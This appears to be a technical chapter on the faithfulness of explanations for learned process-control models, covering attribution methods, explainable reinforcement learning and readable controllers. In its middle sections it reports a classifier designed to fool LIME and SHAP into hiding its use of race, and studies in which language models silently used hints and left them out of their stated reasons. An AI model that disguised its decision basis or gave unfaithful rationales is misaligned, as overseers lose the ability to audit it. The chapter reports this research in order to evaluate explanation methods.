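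For a controller in service, the question is almost always about the model, which favours the first method. However, this method runs the model on combinations such as T1 = 5 and T2 = 0, which never occur while both thermometers work. A formula can handle these combinations, but a neural network has not been trained on them and may produce almost anything. An engineer worried about a particular failure, such as T2 sticking at 0, can avoid the averaging by running the controller with that fault.

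*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists five choices that determine an attribution of this kind, including the baseline and how the method fills in missing inputs, and proposes that studies report all five. Plants need the same information in their decision records. If a record contains "pressure 70%" but neither the method nor the baseline, nobody can tell later what the 70% was a share of.

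### What makes an explanation faithful

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computed. For the thermometer controller, anyone can check this against the formula, in which the valve setting depends only on T1.

Suppose the controller uses only T1, but the operator's display shows "T1 50%, T2 50%". The display is unfaithful, even though it is plausible, because the tray has two thermometers, and stable, because the split looks the same every minute. The controller may also be accurate, meaning that 10 points was the right amount to close the valve, but that doesn't make the display faithful. If T1 drifts and reads 5 degrees too high, "T1 100%" is a faithful explanation of a wrong decision.

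A neural network has no short formula to compare an explanation with, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. Some build a model whose workings they already know and check whether the explanation recovers them. Others change an input and measure how much the output changes. Still others give people the explanation and measure how much better they predict the model's output in a new case.

### Impossibility theorems

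Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a large family of methods, using an attribution to predict how the output will change with an input can be no better than guessing. If one of these methods gives pressure a large negative share of the steam output, engineers can't rely on that to conclude that slightly higher pressure would reduce steam further.

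Their main theorem covers every method with two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness means the shares add up to the difference between the output and the average output on the baseline. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's share is the one its own function would get alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a path from the baseline to the actual inputs.

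Two invented policies that use only the pressure show why the inference fails:

| Pressure | Steam, policy A | Steam, policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 bar (baseline) | 40% | 40% |
| 5.8 bar | 32% | 25% |
| 6.0 bar (now) | 30% | 30% |
| 6.1 bar | 29% | 33% |

At 6.0 bar both outputs are 10 points below the baseline, so a complete method must attribute −10 to pressure in both cases. Yet as the pressure rises further, policy A will keep closing the valve, while policy B has begun to open it. The attribution covers the total change in output from 5.0 to 6.0 bar, but the engineer needs to know how the output will change over the next tenth of a bar.

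The theorem generalises this by showing that, for any local behaviour and any attribution value, some model has both. If a rule uses only the attribution to decide between two behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling", its worst-case rates of correct answers for the two behaviours add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves. The proof assumes that the baseline extends beyond the neighbourhood in question and that the models can represent functions made of a few straight pieces, as ordinary neural networks can.

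This worst-case result doesn't show whether networks trained on real data behave like policy B, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used attributions to judge whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and the plain gradient (the model's slope at the current inputs) did much better on some of the tables, but every method was near chance on images. None of the datasets came from a process plant, but a controller's handful of sensor readings is most like the tables, on which LIME and the plain gradient sometimes did much better than chance.

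As a remedy, they propose deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times. If an input has a visible effect in at least 5% of the range of interest, 45 randomly chosen test values will reveal it with a probability of at least 90%. For ten inputs together, they calculate that roughly 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the cases in which a 5% change moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. This assumes that the model's slope stays within a known limit. Running a small control policy 20,000 times takes very little time. However, the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs tested together, so a plant with hundreds of sensors would have to choose which ones to test.

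### When methods disagree, and when a model hides its basis

People often run several methods and compare them. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with explanation tools. Of them, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. Nearly all said that the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable, so they compared the top-ranked inputs, their order and their signs.

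The researchers then measured disagreement among six methods on four datasets. For a neural network that predicted defendants' risk of reoffending from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated feature rankings for several defendants. Disagreement tended to be worse with more inputs and more complex models. On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. But on images divided into regions, the rankings from LIME and SHAP agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.90.

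In a separate user study, participants saw pairs of conflicting explanations and had to decide which to rely on. In 86% of the responses about how they resolve such conflicts, they used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

Some of this disagreement is harmless, since "10 and 0" and "5 and 5" are correct answers to different questions about the thermometers. But agreement between methods is only weak evidence that their attributions are true of the model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared attributions for a neural network's internal features with the measured effect of intervening on those features. In one part of the network, SHAP and two other methods produced rankings that correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80 but corresponded poorly with the measured effects.

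A developer can also design a model so that these methods give misleading explanations. LIME and SHAP both run the model on artificial inputs, which look different from real data. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that uses a detector trained to tell the two apart. On real data, the classifier's output depended only on a sensitive feature, such as race. On inputs that the detector marked as artificial, it depended on an irrelevant feature instead.

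LIME then ranked the irrelevant feature first for every test case in two of the three datasets, and for 91% in the third. Against SHAP, the disguise removed the sensitive feature from first place in 84% to 100% of cases, though in only 67% and 71% when the decoy used two features. But the classifiers built to fool SHAP made the same decision as the undisguised original in only 75% to 91% of cases, whereas those built to fool LIME always matched it.

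A supplier of control software has little reason to build such a disguise, but the weakness it exploits exists anyway. If T1 and T2 always agreed during training, nothing in the training determined what the network does when they differ. SHAP and LIME sample those cases, so part of the explanation describes behaviour that never occurs in normal operation. A plant that accepts a supplier's explanations as proof of how the model works, without also testing the model, is relying on the supplier's good faith.

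### The objection from formal logic

Joao Marques-Silva and his colleagues object to the most common definition of Shapley values for machine learning, even when the software computes them exactly. They start from a logical notion called an abductive explanation, which is a smallest set of inputs whose current values guarantee the output, whatever values the other inputs take. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set.

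One of their examples has two inputs, here described as switches:

| Switch A | Switch B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | 1 |
| On | Off | 1 |
| Off | On | 1.5 |
| Off | Off | −0.5 |

Both switches are on and the output is 1. Switch A being on guarantees this output by itself, so A is relevant and B is irrelevant. The Shapley values reverse this. The average output over all four switch settings is 0.75. Fixing A first raises the expected output to 1, so A contributes +0.25. Fixing B first raises it to 1.25, and fixing A afterwards lowers it to 1, so A contributes −0.25. A's Shapley value is the average of these two contributions, which is 0, while B's is 0.25. Because the switches are independent, both methods from the thermometer example give the same result.

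In *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), Marques-Silva and Huang checked how common this is in all 65,534 non-constant functions of four on-off inputs. In 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant input outranked a relevant one for at least one combination of inputs. They conclude that the concept is fundamentally flawed. A milder reading is also possible, because their table shows the problem in only about 10% of cases across all functions and input combinations (105,184 of 1,048,544). These counts treat every combination of inputs as equally likely, but in a plant some combinations are more likely than others.

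A's zero is correct as an average of +0.25 and −0.25, but people can easily misread it as "no influence". Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that treated eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero as having had no effect on patients' survival.

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) traces the problem to the choice of v(S) and keeps Shapley's formula. It redefines v(S) as 1 if the inputs in S guarantee the output and 0 if they don't. Switch A then gets a score of 1 and switch B gets 0. A valve position varies continuously, so an engineer has to choose a tolerance, such as one percentage point, within which two outputs count as the same.

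The new score is hard to compute. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that deciding whether an input is relevant is already NP-hard for very simple classifiers, so no score that gives zero to exactly the irrelevant inputs can be computed efficiently in general. The tool nuSHAP avoids this difficulty by checking the guarantee only against a sample of inputs, so an unsampled input could still break it. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, compared nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on eleven datasets. When they ranked SHAP's scores by size, the average overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for a small table of flower measurements. They describe this as essentially no correlation, which fits most of the datasets but not the flower measurements.

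### Reasons written by a language model

A written rationale, like those from Rosenthal's supervisor, can also be faithful or unfaithful to what drove the decision, even though it does not assign each input a share of the output.

Researchers often test whether a model's explanation is faithful by asking the same question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint evidently made the difference, and a faithful explanation should mention it. For a plant, the hint might be a remark in the shift log that the night crew usually cuts the steam to 30%. In earlier studies reviewed by *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), models trained to reason step by step rarely mentioned the hints they had used. In one of these studies, researchers predicted whether a model would use a hint from its internal activity before it had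 written a word. They did as well as a second language model that had the complete written reasoning.

Later results depend on whether one examines a model's reasoning or its answer. Reasoning models write a long "thinking" passage before the answer, and users often see only the answer. In *Lie to Me* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93.0% of its thinking passages and in none of its answers. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the figures were 97.8% and 5.3%. A decision record that stored only the final rationale would have lost nearly all of these admissions. The measurement is also uncertain, since two ways of scoring the same outputs gave overall faithfulness rates of 69.7% and 82.6%.

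Hint tests look for failures, so they reveal little about how useful an ordinary explanation is. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured that with a prediction test. A model answered a question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted what it would answer for a similar patient who differed in one or two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

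(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, for example, the explanation has delivered 5 of a possible 20 points, or 25%.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the scores ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer, even when that model was stronger. This suggests that the explanations contain some information about the model that an outsider could not get from the answer alone. But 5% to 15% of them were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the new case wrong after reading them. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether to let a car drive on and kill four men or steer it into four women. It let the car drive on and cited a principle of not taking active measures, but when the men and women were swapped, it steered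 the car into the men.

The questions had two possible answers and the readers were other language models, so the percentages don't apply to a supervisor that sets targets for a column. The same method can still be used to test the supervisor. An engineer could read the rationale "Pressure is rising while cooling-water flow falls", predict what the targets would be with normal cooling-water flow, and then run the supervisor on that case to check the prediction. Over a few hundred cases, the plant's engineers would learn how far they can trust the supervisor's rationales.

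### Explanations as a debugging tool

Many practitioners accept most of these criticisms and still use attributions. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) takes no side on whether explanations make models transparent, and treats explanations as signals to use alongside other debugging, validation and verification. It also proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree more. That would confuse users less, but methods that agree with each other can still be unfaithful to the model.

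An attribution can help with debugging even if its figures are inaccurate. Suppose one assigns 15% of a steam cut to the outdoor temperature. The engineer investigates and finds that all the training data came from one summer, when hot days and warm cooling water went together. The policy has learned to use the weather as a proxy for the cooling water's temperature, and it may fail in winter. The engineer confirms the problem by changing the outdoor temperature input and rerunning the policy, so the attribution was useful even if the true figure was 5% or 30%.

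A low share deserves more caution, because switch A had a Shapley value of zero even though it alone guaranteed the output. If an attribution gives the cooling-water flow 0%, the engineer still has to vary the flow over the range it could reach in a failure and see what the policy does.

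## Explaining actions taken inside a feedback loop

An attribution divides the output of one calculation among its inputs. In a control loop, that output changes the plant, and the changed plant supplies the inputs for the next calculation. The current readings are therefore partly the result of the controller's earlier actions, and the event that started the sequence may have happened long before.

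### A level controller and a change in the feed

Liquid collects at the base of the example column, and a valve in the drain line keeps it at the right level. Suppose a simple controller sets this valve once a minute:

u(t) = u(t−1) + 2 · e(t)

Here u is the valve opening in percent and e is how far the level is above its setpoint, in percentage points. The valve was last at 50% and the level is 1 point too high, so the new opening is 50 + 2 × 1 = 52%. The example leaves out another term that a working level controller needs to stop the level from swinging up and down.

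Suppose an operator asks why the valve is at 52%, and the controller's two inputs are the previous valve position and the level error. With a baseline of zero for both, the previous position accounts for 50 of the 52 points, or 96%, and the level error for the other 4%. The arithmetic is right, but the operator learns only that the valve is at 52% because it was at 50% a minute earlier.

The valve opened because the feed to the column increased 20 minutes earlier. The extra liquid took about 15 minutes to run down through the trays. Since then, the level has been 1 point too high at every reading, and the valve has opened from 40% in steps of 2 points. The feed flow isn't an input to the formula, so no method that divides the output among the inputs can attribute any of the output to it.

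A better baseline helps a little. Compared with the situation before the feed change, when the valve was at 40% and the error was zero, there are 12 points to explain. The engineer can also replace the previous valve position with the calculation that produced it, and keep going back:

u(t) = 40 + 2 · (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 52

| Calculation | Previous valve position | Level errors |
|---|---|---|
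| Last step only, zero baseline | 50 points (96%) | 2 points (4%) |
| Last step only, baseline from before the feed change | 10 points (83%) | 2 points (17%) |
| All six steps, same baseline | 0 points | 12 points (100%) |

The last row is the most helpful, but a high level is still only a symptom. To trace it back to the feed, the engineer needs to know how the column works, and the controller's formula doesn't contain that information.

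### Why the current inputs are not enough

*A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) argues that the usual categories of explainable AI fit reinforcement learning badly, because researchers developed them for models that predict from data, not for agents that interact with an environment. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviewed more than 250 papers and found no agreed way to classify them. It sorted them by whether they explain a whole policy, a single action or a sequence of interactions, which is the kind of explanation the level controller's 52% needs.

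The problem is unavoidable in chemical plants. *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control* (Devarakonda, Sun et al., 2025) describes reinforcement learning as intrinsically closed-loop. It also notes that sensors often can't measure the full state of a process, so the software has to estimate the rest from past observations. An explanation may then attribute much of an action to an estimated quantity that no instrument in the plant displays.

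When a controller responds early to a disturbance, the error stays small, so an attribution method assigns it a small share of the action and makes it look less important than it is. Interactions between loops also make actions harder to explain. When the learned controller opens the reflux valve at the top of the column, more liquid runs down, and the drain valve at the base opens some minutes later. The level controller's record contains the level and the valve position but not the reflux, so the record alone cannot be used to trace the drain valve's movement back to the reflux valve.

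*Explaining deep reinforcement learning based control strategy optimization* applies SHAP to an agent for an industrial cooling system and reports that internal temperatures dominated the agent's decisions, while electricity price and weather had only minor influence. But weather also affects the internal temperatures, so some of its influence can reach the agent through them. A low SHAP share for weather means that the agent responds little to the weather reading itself, but a hot week could still change most of what the agent does.

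Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed plant example in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*. Using a simulator fitted to about two weeks of measurements, they trained a policy for the three compressors that supply a tool factory with compressed air. On one representative day's demand, the policy would have used about 4% less energy than the installed controller, because it kept the pressure lower.

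They then varied the demand forecast at fixed pressures and plotted the policy's response, measured the policy's slope at 800 random states, and computed SHAP values. Pressure ranked first in every set-up, usually followed by the demand forecast for the next five seconds. In one set-up, SHAP ranked a compressor's current load above that forecast, while the slopes gave the opposite order.

Because the states were random, the averages describe the policy over many conceivable conditions, including some that it would never bring about in operation. The network also has a memory component, but the attributions cover only the pressure, the forecasts and the compressor loads, so the stored information has no share of its own. Bezold and colleagues also tracked the SHAP values through artificial sweeps of pressure and demand, which shows how the shares change over time but doesn't link an action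 to the earlier action that made it necessary.

When the same kind of policy had been trained for only five rounds, SHAP instead ranked a compressor's load as the top input. The researchers conclude that explanations are informative only once a policy performs reasonably well. The result may also mean that SHAP correctly showed a half-trained network relying on the wrong input, which an engineer would want to know before commissioning it.

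### Reasons that lie in the future

Reinforcement learning trains a policy on expected future reward, so the best justification for an action may be something that hasn't happened yet. Suppose a learned controller replaces the level formula and also opens the valve from 50% to 52%. The operator asks, "Why not leave it at 50%?" This question is contrastive because answering it requires comparing the action with one particular alternative. Methods for answering such questions are still under-represented in the literature that Saulières reviewed.

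Reward decomposition answers by splitting the expected reward into the objectives that make it up. The quantity to split is the Q-value, the expected total reward if the controller takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = E[ Σₖ Σₜ γᵗ · r(t, k) ]

The index k stands for the objective, t for the time step and γ for the discount factor. For the drain valve, with invented figures, the two actions might compare like this:

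| Objective | Open to 52% | Stay at 50% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level near its setpoint | −4 | −9 | +5 |
| Steady flow to the next unit | −3 | −1 | −2 |
| Little valve movement | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Total | −8 | −10 | +2 |

Opening the valve disturbs the next unit and adds some wear, which together lose 3 points, but it gains 5 points on the level. An engineer can also split the total by time to see when each gain or loss is expected.

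Whether the table accurately describes how the controller chose depends on the algorithm. In deep Q-learning, the controller picks the action with the highest Q-value, so the table comes close to describing the choice. Devarakonda and colleagues explain that other methods use one network, the actor, to choose the action and a second, the critic, to estimate its value. After training, the actor can run without the critic. For these methods, the table explains why training would have favoured 52%, but not what the actor computed to produce that number.

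An engineer needs a causal model to trace the level back to the feed. The model is a graph with arrows from causes to effects (feed to tray flow, tray flow to level, level to valve) and an equation for each arrow. The engineer removes the feed change and recalculates everything after it. The level then stays at its setpoint, every error is zero and the valve stays at 40%, so the feed change accounts for all 12 points. But someone has to draw the graph, and if they leave out the reflux valve, the calculation will attribute liquid from the reflux to the feed. Qing and colleagues add that most existing methods cover only what an agent perceives and does, whereas a full causal account would include its goals and expectations.

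Brandner and Lucia avoid part of the difficulty by using reinforcement learning to tune only the numbers in a written operating recipe, whose steps an engineer can read.

### TalkToAgent

In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) make several of these methods available through a question-and-answer interface. They test it on a simulation of four water tanks, in which two upper tanks drain into two lower ones. Every 20 seconds, a learned policy sets the voltages of two pumps to keep the lower tanks at their target levels. Each pump's water reaches more than one tank, so correcting the level in one lower tank disturbs the level in the other.

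A user types a question, and the language model GPT-4.1 selects a tool and its settings. It uses SHAP for questions about which readings mattered, decomposed rewards along a simulated future for questions about the policy's goals, and further simulations for "why not" and "what if" questions. It then writes up the result. If an answer needs new code, the model also writes, checks and repairs that code.

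Users can ask about alternatives in three forms. They can name fixed voltages, describe a manner such as "more conservative", or propose another controller, such as one that only switches the pumps between two settings. For a change of manner, the software smooths the original voltages a(t) into new ones a′(t):

a′(t) = a′(t−1) + α · [ a(t) − a′(t−1) ]

If the policy had raised a pump from 4 to 6 volts and held it there, smoothing with α = 0.3 would give 4.6 volts at the first step and 5.02 at the second. But the policy chose its voltages for the original tank levels, and the simulated alternative applies a smoothed copy of those voltages however the levels change. The simulation therefore tests only a gentler sequence of voltages. A cautious controller that kept responding to the levels might have done better.

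Kim and colleagues first tested whether the system understood questions, using 90 they had written and repeating the experiment ten times. GPT-4.1 chose the right type of tool 97.5% of the time when its instructions included a few examples and 96.6% of the time without them. The smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, reached 88.7% with examples and 85.0% without. GPT-4.1 also got all the settings right, including values of α for words such as "conservative".

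The second test covered ten requests for a replacement controller, each repeated seven times with up to ten attempts at the code. A separate debugging step reduced the number of attempts and failures. Without it, the system often repeated the same error. The checking step also caught programs that ran without errors but did the wrong thing, such as one that didn't keep a pump at full power whenever a level fell below the requested limit.

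These scores measure whether the system picked the right tool and produced working code. The evidence for the truth of the explanations is a set of examples that the researchers judged themselves. In one example, a user asks why the pumps don't do the opposite to prevent an inverse response, in which a tank level first moves away from its new target. In the main text, the simulated alternative immediately relieves the problem in the first tank but worsens it in the second. The full answer in the supplement leaves out that brief benefit and describes both levels as destabilised. The system advises against the change in both versions, but an operator who cared most about the first tank would want to know about the benefit.

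The supplement also corrects an error in the SHAP software. The correction slightly changed the attributions and the accompanying text, but not the paper's main conclusions. A reader of the original answer could not have spotted the error, because the language model described the faulty numbers as fluently as the corrected ones.

No plant operators took part in these tests, which is common in the field. Dorsch and Moll (2025) reviewed work on explainable reinforcement learning from 2017 to 2025 and found that researchers rarely measured whether explanations improved people's decisions.

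### Resilience and runaway reactors

In *Resilience-based explainable reinforcement learning in chemical process safety* (2024), Szatmári, Horváth and colleagues applied explainable reinforcement learning to a setting where mistakes are more dangerous than in water tanks. Resilience is a plant's ability to keep working through an upset and recover from it. One simple measure is the share of normal performance that remains. If production falls to 60% of normal for 30 minutes of a two-hour period and is normal for the other 90, the plant keeps (90 + 0.6 × 30) / 120 = 90% of its performance.

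A measure like this lets an operator compare actions by their results. In a neighbouring field, *Explainable deep reinforcement learning for resilient and battery-aware microgrid control* describes an agent for small electricity networks whose reward combines a resilience index with a term for battery life, and interprets the agent with SHAP and LIME. Attributing an action to the agent's inputs would still not show an operator how much resilience the action was expected to preserve, because the software would have to split the reward into its separate terms to show that.

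Kummer, who co-wrote the 2024 study, lists two later papers in *Self-learning Agents in Process and Systems Engineering*. The first, from 2025, covers decision support in layered process control. The second, by Fricz and colleagues (2026), covers reactor runaway, a sudden rise in temperature when a reaction produces heat faster than the cooling can remove it. Mathematical criteria detect the onset of a runaway, and the agent can receive a penalty for unsafe behaviour. Kummer asks how large that penalty should be and lists a trial in a laboratory pilot plant as future work.

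A decomposed reward can expose the size of the penalty for a runaway. Suppose an action yields 5 extra units of production but raises the chance of a runaway by one in a hundred. If the penalty is 100 units, the expected loss is 1 and the policy learns to take the risk, whereas a penalty of 10,000 raises the expected loss to 100 and the policy learns not to. An explanation that reads "production +5, runaway −1" would let a safety engineer see that somebody had set the penalty at 100 units, and object.

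### Explained fault detection

Feedback also complicates explanations from fault detectors, even though detectors don't control the process. In one of the standard faults of the Tennessee Eastman process, the reactor's cooling water suddenly arrives warmer than usual. The temperature controller opens the cooling-water valve further, and the reactor soon returns to its normal temperature, but the valve position stays abnormal.

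Suppose a detector measures how far each signal is from its average, in standard deviations, and adds up the squares. If the reactor temperature is 0.2 away and the valve position is 5 away, the alarm score is 0.04 + 25 = 25.04, and the valve accounts for 99.8% of it. An operator who sees that figure may send a technician to inspect the valve, which is working correctly. The score doesn't include the temperature of the incoming water because the simulated plant has no sensor for it.

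A display would help more if it also showed that the valve is open unusually far for this reactor temperature, which suggests warmer cooling water, a dirty heat exchanger or a reaction that produces more heat than usual. ABB's dashboard for LEAG gave operators some context of this kind.

The case for explaining such detectors is stronger than the evidence that the explanations find the right cause. *Explainable AI for trustworthy intelligent process monitoring* (Johannssen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI-based control charts, which raise an alarm when a process leaves its normal range, need built-in explanations. Conventional charts often rely on assumptions that fail in complex, changing plants, and the AI versions that replace them are opaque. A useful test on the simulated Tennessee Eastman process would compare the signals that the explanation ranks highest with the fault that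 was introduced, and count separately the faults that a control loop had already compensated for.

### When the simulator is wrong or the answer is late

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a simulation model, which a real plant may not have. A poor model can be worse than none. Suppose the drain valve balances the inflow at a certain opening, and each percentage point of difference from that opening changes the level by 0.1 point a minute. The level starts 1 point too high. If the valve then stays where it is for ten minutes, the level ends up here:

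| Opening that balances the inflow | Final level error at 50% | Final level error at 52% |
|---|---|---|
| 51%, as in the simulator | +2 | 0 |
| 53% | +4 | +2 |
| 49% | 0 | −2 |

According to the simulator, 52% brings the level back to its setpoint and 50% doesn't. If the true balance is at 53%, 52% is still the better choice, but the level doesn't return to its setpoint. If it is at 49%, leaving it at 50% would have been right, and an error of 2 percentage points in the inflow was enough to reverse the explanation.

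The other methods depend on a model in different ways. Attribution needs only the policy, so errors in a simulator don't change the share assigned to each input. A critic trained in a simulator carries the simulator's errors into every decomposed reward. A causal model also describes the plant and can be wrong in the same ways. If engineers used the same simulator to train the policy and generate its explanations, the explanations will be consistent with the policy even where the simulator is wrong. For the chosen action, engineers can at least compare the predicted result with later sensor measurements.

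Simulating alternatives also takes time. Suppose a simulator runs 100 times faster than the plant. One hour of simulated operation then takes 36 seconds, and comparing five alternatives one after another takes three minutes. In that time, the column's learned controller makes three more decisions. If the pressure is rising by 0.3 bar a minute, it goes up by 0.9 bar, most of the way from the alarm at 6 bar to the trip at 7. Running the five simulations in parallel would cut the wait to 36 seconds, but the operator would still have to read the results and decide whether to believe them.

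## Controllers that can be read and controllers that can be verified

Operators would not need a simulation to explain a valve movement if they could read the reason in the controller itself. Engineers can sometimes build a learned controller that is readable in this way, and they can sometimes prove, before a controller enters service, that it respects certain limits. These are separate properties, though people often treat them as one. A readable controller has logic that an engineer can follow from the inputs to the output. A verified controller comes with a proof that it keeps a stated limit in every situation within a stated range. A PID loop is readable, but a badly tuned one can still drive a column past its pressure limit. Nobody can follow a network's 10,000 parameters by eye, but a computer may be able to prove that the valve position they produce never exceeds 50%.

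### Decision trees copied from a network

A decision tree is a series of comparisons, such as "pressure above 5.5 bar?", in which each answer leads to another comparison or to an action. Saulières counted 54 works that train a readable policy directly and 34 that first train an opaque policy and then a readable imitation of it. Half of the imitations are decision trees.

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a method that trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network. VIPER runs the trained network, records each state with the network's action, and fits a tree to these pairs. It then puts the tree in control, because the tree's mistakes lead to states that the network never visited. It adds those states to the data, each with the action the network would take, and fits a new tree. After a set number of rounds,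 it keeps the best tree.

VIPER also gives each state a weight that depends on how much a mistake there would cost:

weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

V(s) is the total reward expected if the network acts from state s onwards, and min Q(s, a) is the total if the worst available action is taken first and the network acts after that. The weight is the difference between them. Suppose the values are 10 and 9.8 when the column is at 5.0 bar, where a slightly wrong valve move hardly matters. The weight is then 0.2. At 6.8 bar, where a wrong move sets off the trip, the values are 10 and −90, and the weight is 100. The tree therefore gets most of its detail in states where a wrong move loses the most reward.

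| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified game of Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The trees for the first three tasks got the maximum score, and the robot's tree lost about 4%. An earlier method without the weights needed 7,967 nodes to play Atari Pong equally well.

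These results matter for a plant only if the tree controls the valve in place of the network. If the network stays in control, the tree is another after-the-fact explanation, and its output can differ from the network's.

### Formulas, recipes and physics

Mitrai (2025), in *Discovering interpretable piecewise nonlinear model predictive control laws via symbolic decision trees*, imitated a model predictive controller for a simulated stirred-tank reactor. The controller sets the inflow F, in litres a minute, from the reactant's concentration x. From 50 solved cases, the software found a tree of seven nodes, with three comparisons and four formulas. For concentrations between 0.48 and 0.62, the formula is

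F = 50.035 · x³ · e^x − 1.62 · x · e^(1/x) + 20.739 · x² · e^(1/x)

At the target concentration of 0.6 this gives 54.1. An engineer can check that number against the reactor's equation, because the inflow has to replace what the reaction consumes, which is 54 litres a minute. The tree performed about as well as the original controller in closed loop. Its average error on new cases was 0.06, compared with 1.87 for an ordinary tree of the same depth with a constant at the end of each branch. However, this reactor has only one state variable, while a column has dozens.

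The operating recipes that Brandner and Lucia tune are readable too, and tuning them takes far less data than ordinary reinforcement learning.

Another compromise is a physical model with a small learned part. The more of the decision the physical model determines, the less is left to explain. Suppose a heat balance shows that the column's feed needs 900 kW and that each tonne of steam an hour supplies 600 kW, so the basic steam target is 1.5 tonnes an hour. A network multiplies this target by a correction factor for heat losses and dirty tubes, and a fixed rule keeps the factor between 0.9 and 1.1. Nobody can read the network, but the target stays between 1.35 and 1.65 tonnes an hour whatever it computes.

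### Model predictive control as a table

Ordinary MPC solves an optimisation problem at every step, while explicit MPC solves it in advance for all states. If the plant model is linear and the cost quadratic, the solution is a table that divides the states into regions and gives each region its own linear rule.

A version for the example column that looks only one minute ahead is small enough to derive here. Let x be the pressure above its target of 5 bar, and u the steam valve's distance from its usual 40%. Suppose each percentage point of steam changes the pressure by 0.02 bar over the next minute. The controller minimises

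(x + 0.02u)² + 0.0004u²

so it weighs the next pressure error against the size of the valve correction. Setting the derivative to zero gives u = −25x. If the valve may move only between 0% and 65%, the complete controller is:

| Pressure p | Steam valve |
|---|---|
| Below 4 bar | 65% |
| 4 to 6.6 bar | 40 − 25 · (p − 5) |
| Above 6.6 bar | 0% |

Each region corresponds to one combination of limits that the best solution reaches. The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the horizon. A valve can be at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between at each step, so ten steps allow up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. *Explicit MPC for the constrained zonotope case with low-rank matrix updates* (2025) calls this growth the main challenge of the method. *Explicit Distributed MPC* (2026) found the same growth when the number of connected subsystems rose from two to five.

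Many combinations never occur, though, so real tables can be much smaller than the worst case. Silva and Silvestre (2026), in *Certifiable Explicit Model Predictive Control for Spacecraft Rendezvous under Bounded Disturbances*, built one for a spacecraft with six state variables. At a horizon of 51 steps, the table takes up 10.5 megabytes and a lookup takes less than 300 nanoseconds. Lookups also have a predictable running time. According to *Automatic Generation of Explicit Quadratic Programming Solvers* (2025), engineers can calculate the maximum number of operations beforehand, and the program never divides, so it cannot fail by dividing by zero.

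### Rudin's argument and the size of readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. She reasoned that an explanation cannot match an opaque model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model. Anyone who relies on the explanation therefore has to trust both it and the model, and either may be wrong. She also disputed that readable models must be less accurate, particularly when the inputs are meaningful quantities and not raw pixels. One of her examples was a short list of rules about age and past offences that predicted reoffending about as well as a proprietary risk score.

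Her argument fits plant controllers well because their inputs are pressures, temperatures and flows. The small decision trees for the pole and the reactor also support it, because they lost little or no performance.

Her critics reply that a readable form doesn't guarantee that anyone can read the result. A tree with 9,757 nodes has 4,879 end points, and an engineer who spent a minute on each would need 81 hours. If each number in the spacecraft table takes eight bytes, the table holds about 1.3 million numbers, and reading them at one a second would take 15 days. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that software can always list the comparisons that led a deep tree to one action, but a person cannot work through the whole tree. A large tree is therefore useful for investigating the decision at 14:32, but of little use for approving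 the controller beforehand.

Even short formulas can be hard to read. For concentrations above 0.69, Mitrai's tree gives

F = 71.983 + 1.088 · e^x − 0.407 · x² · e^x + 0.421 · x · e^(1/x)

The result is 75.0 at concentrations of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Mitrai acknowledges that the rule just sets the inflow to its maximum, but few engineers would see that from the four terms.

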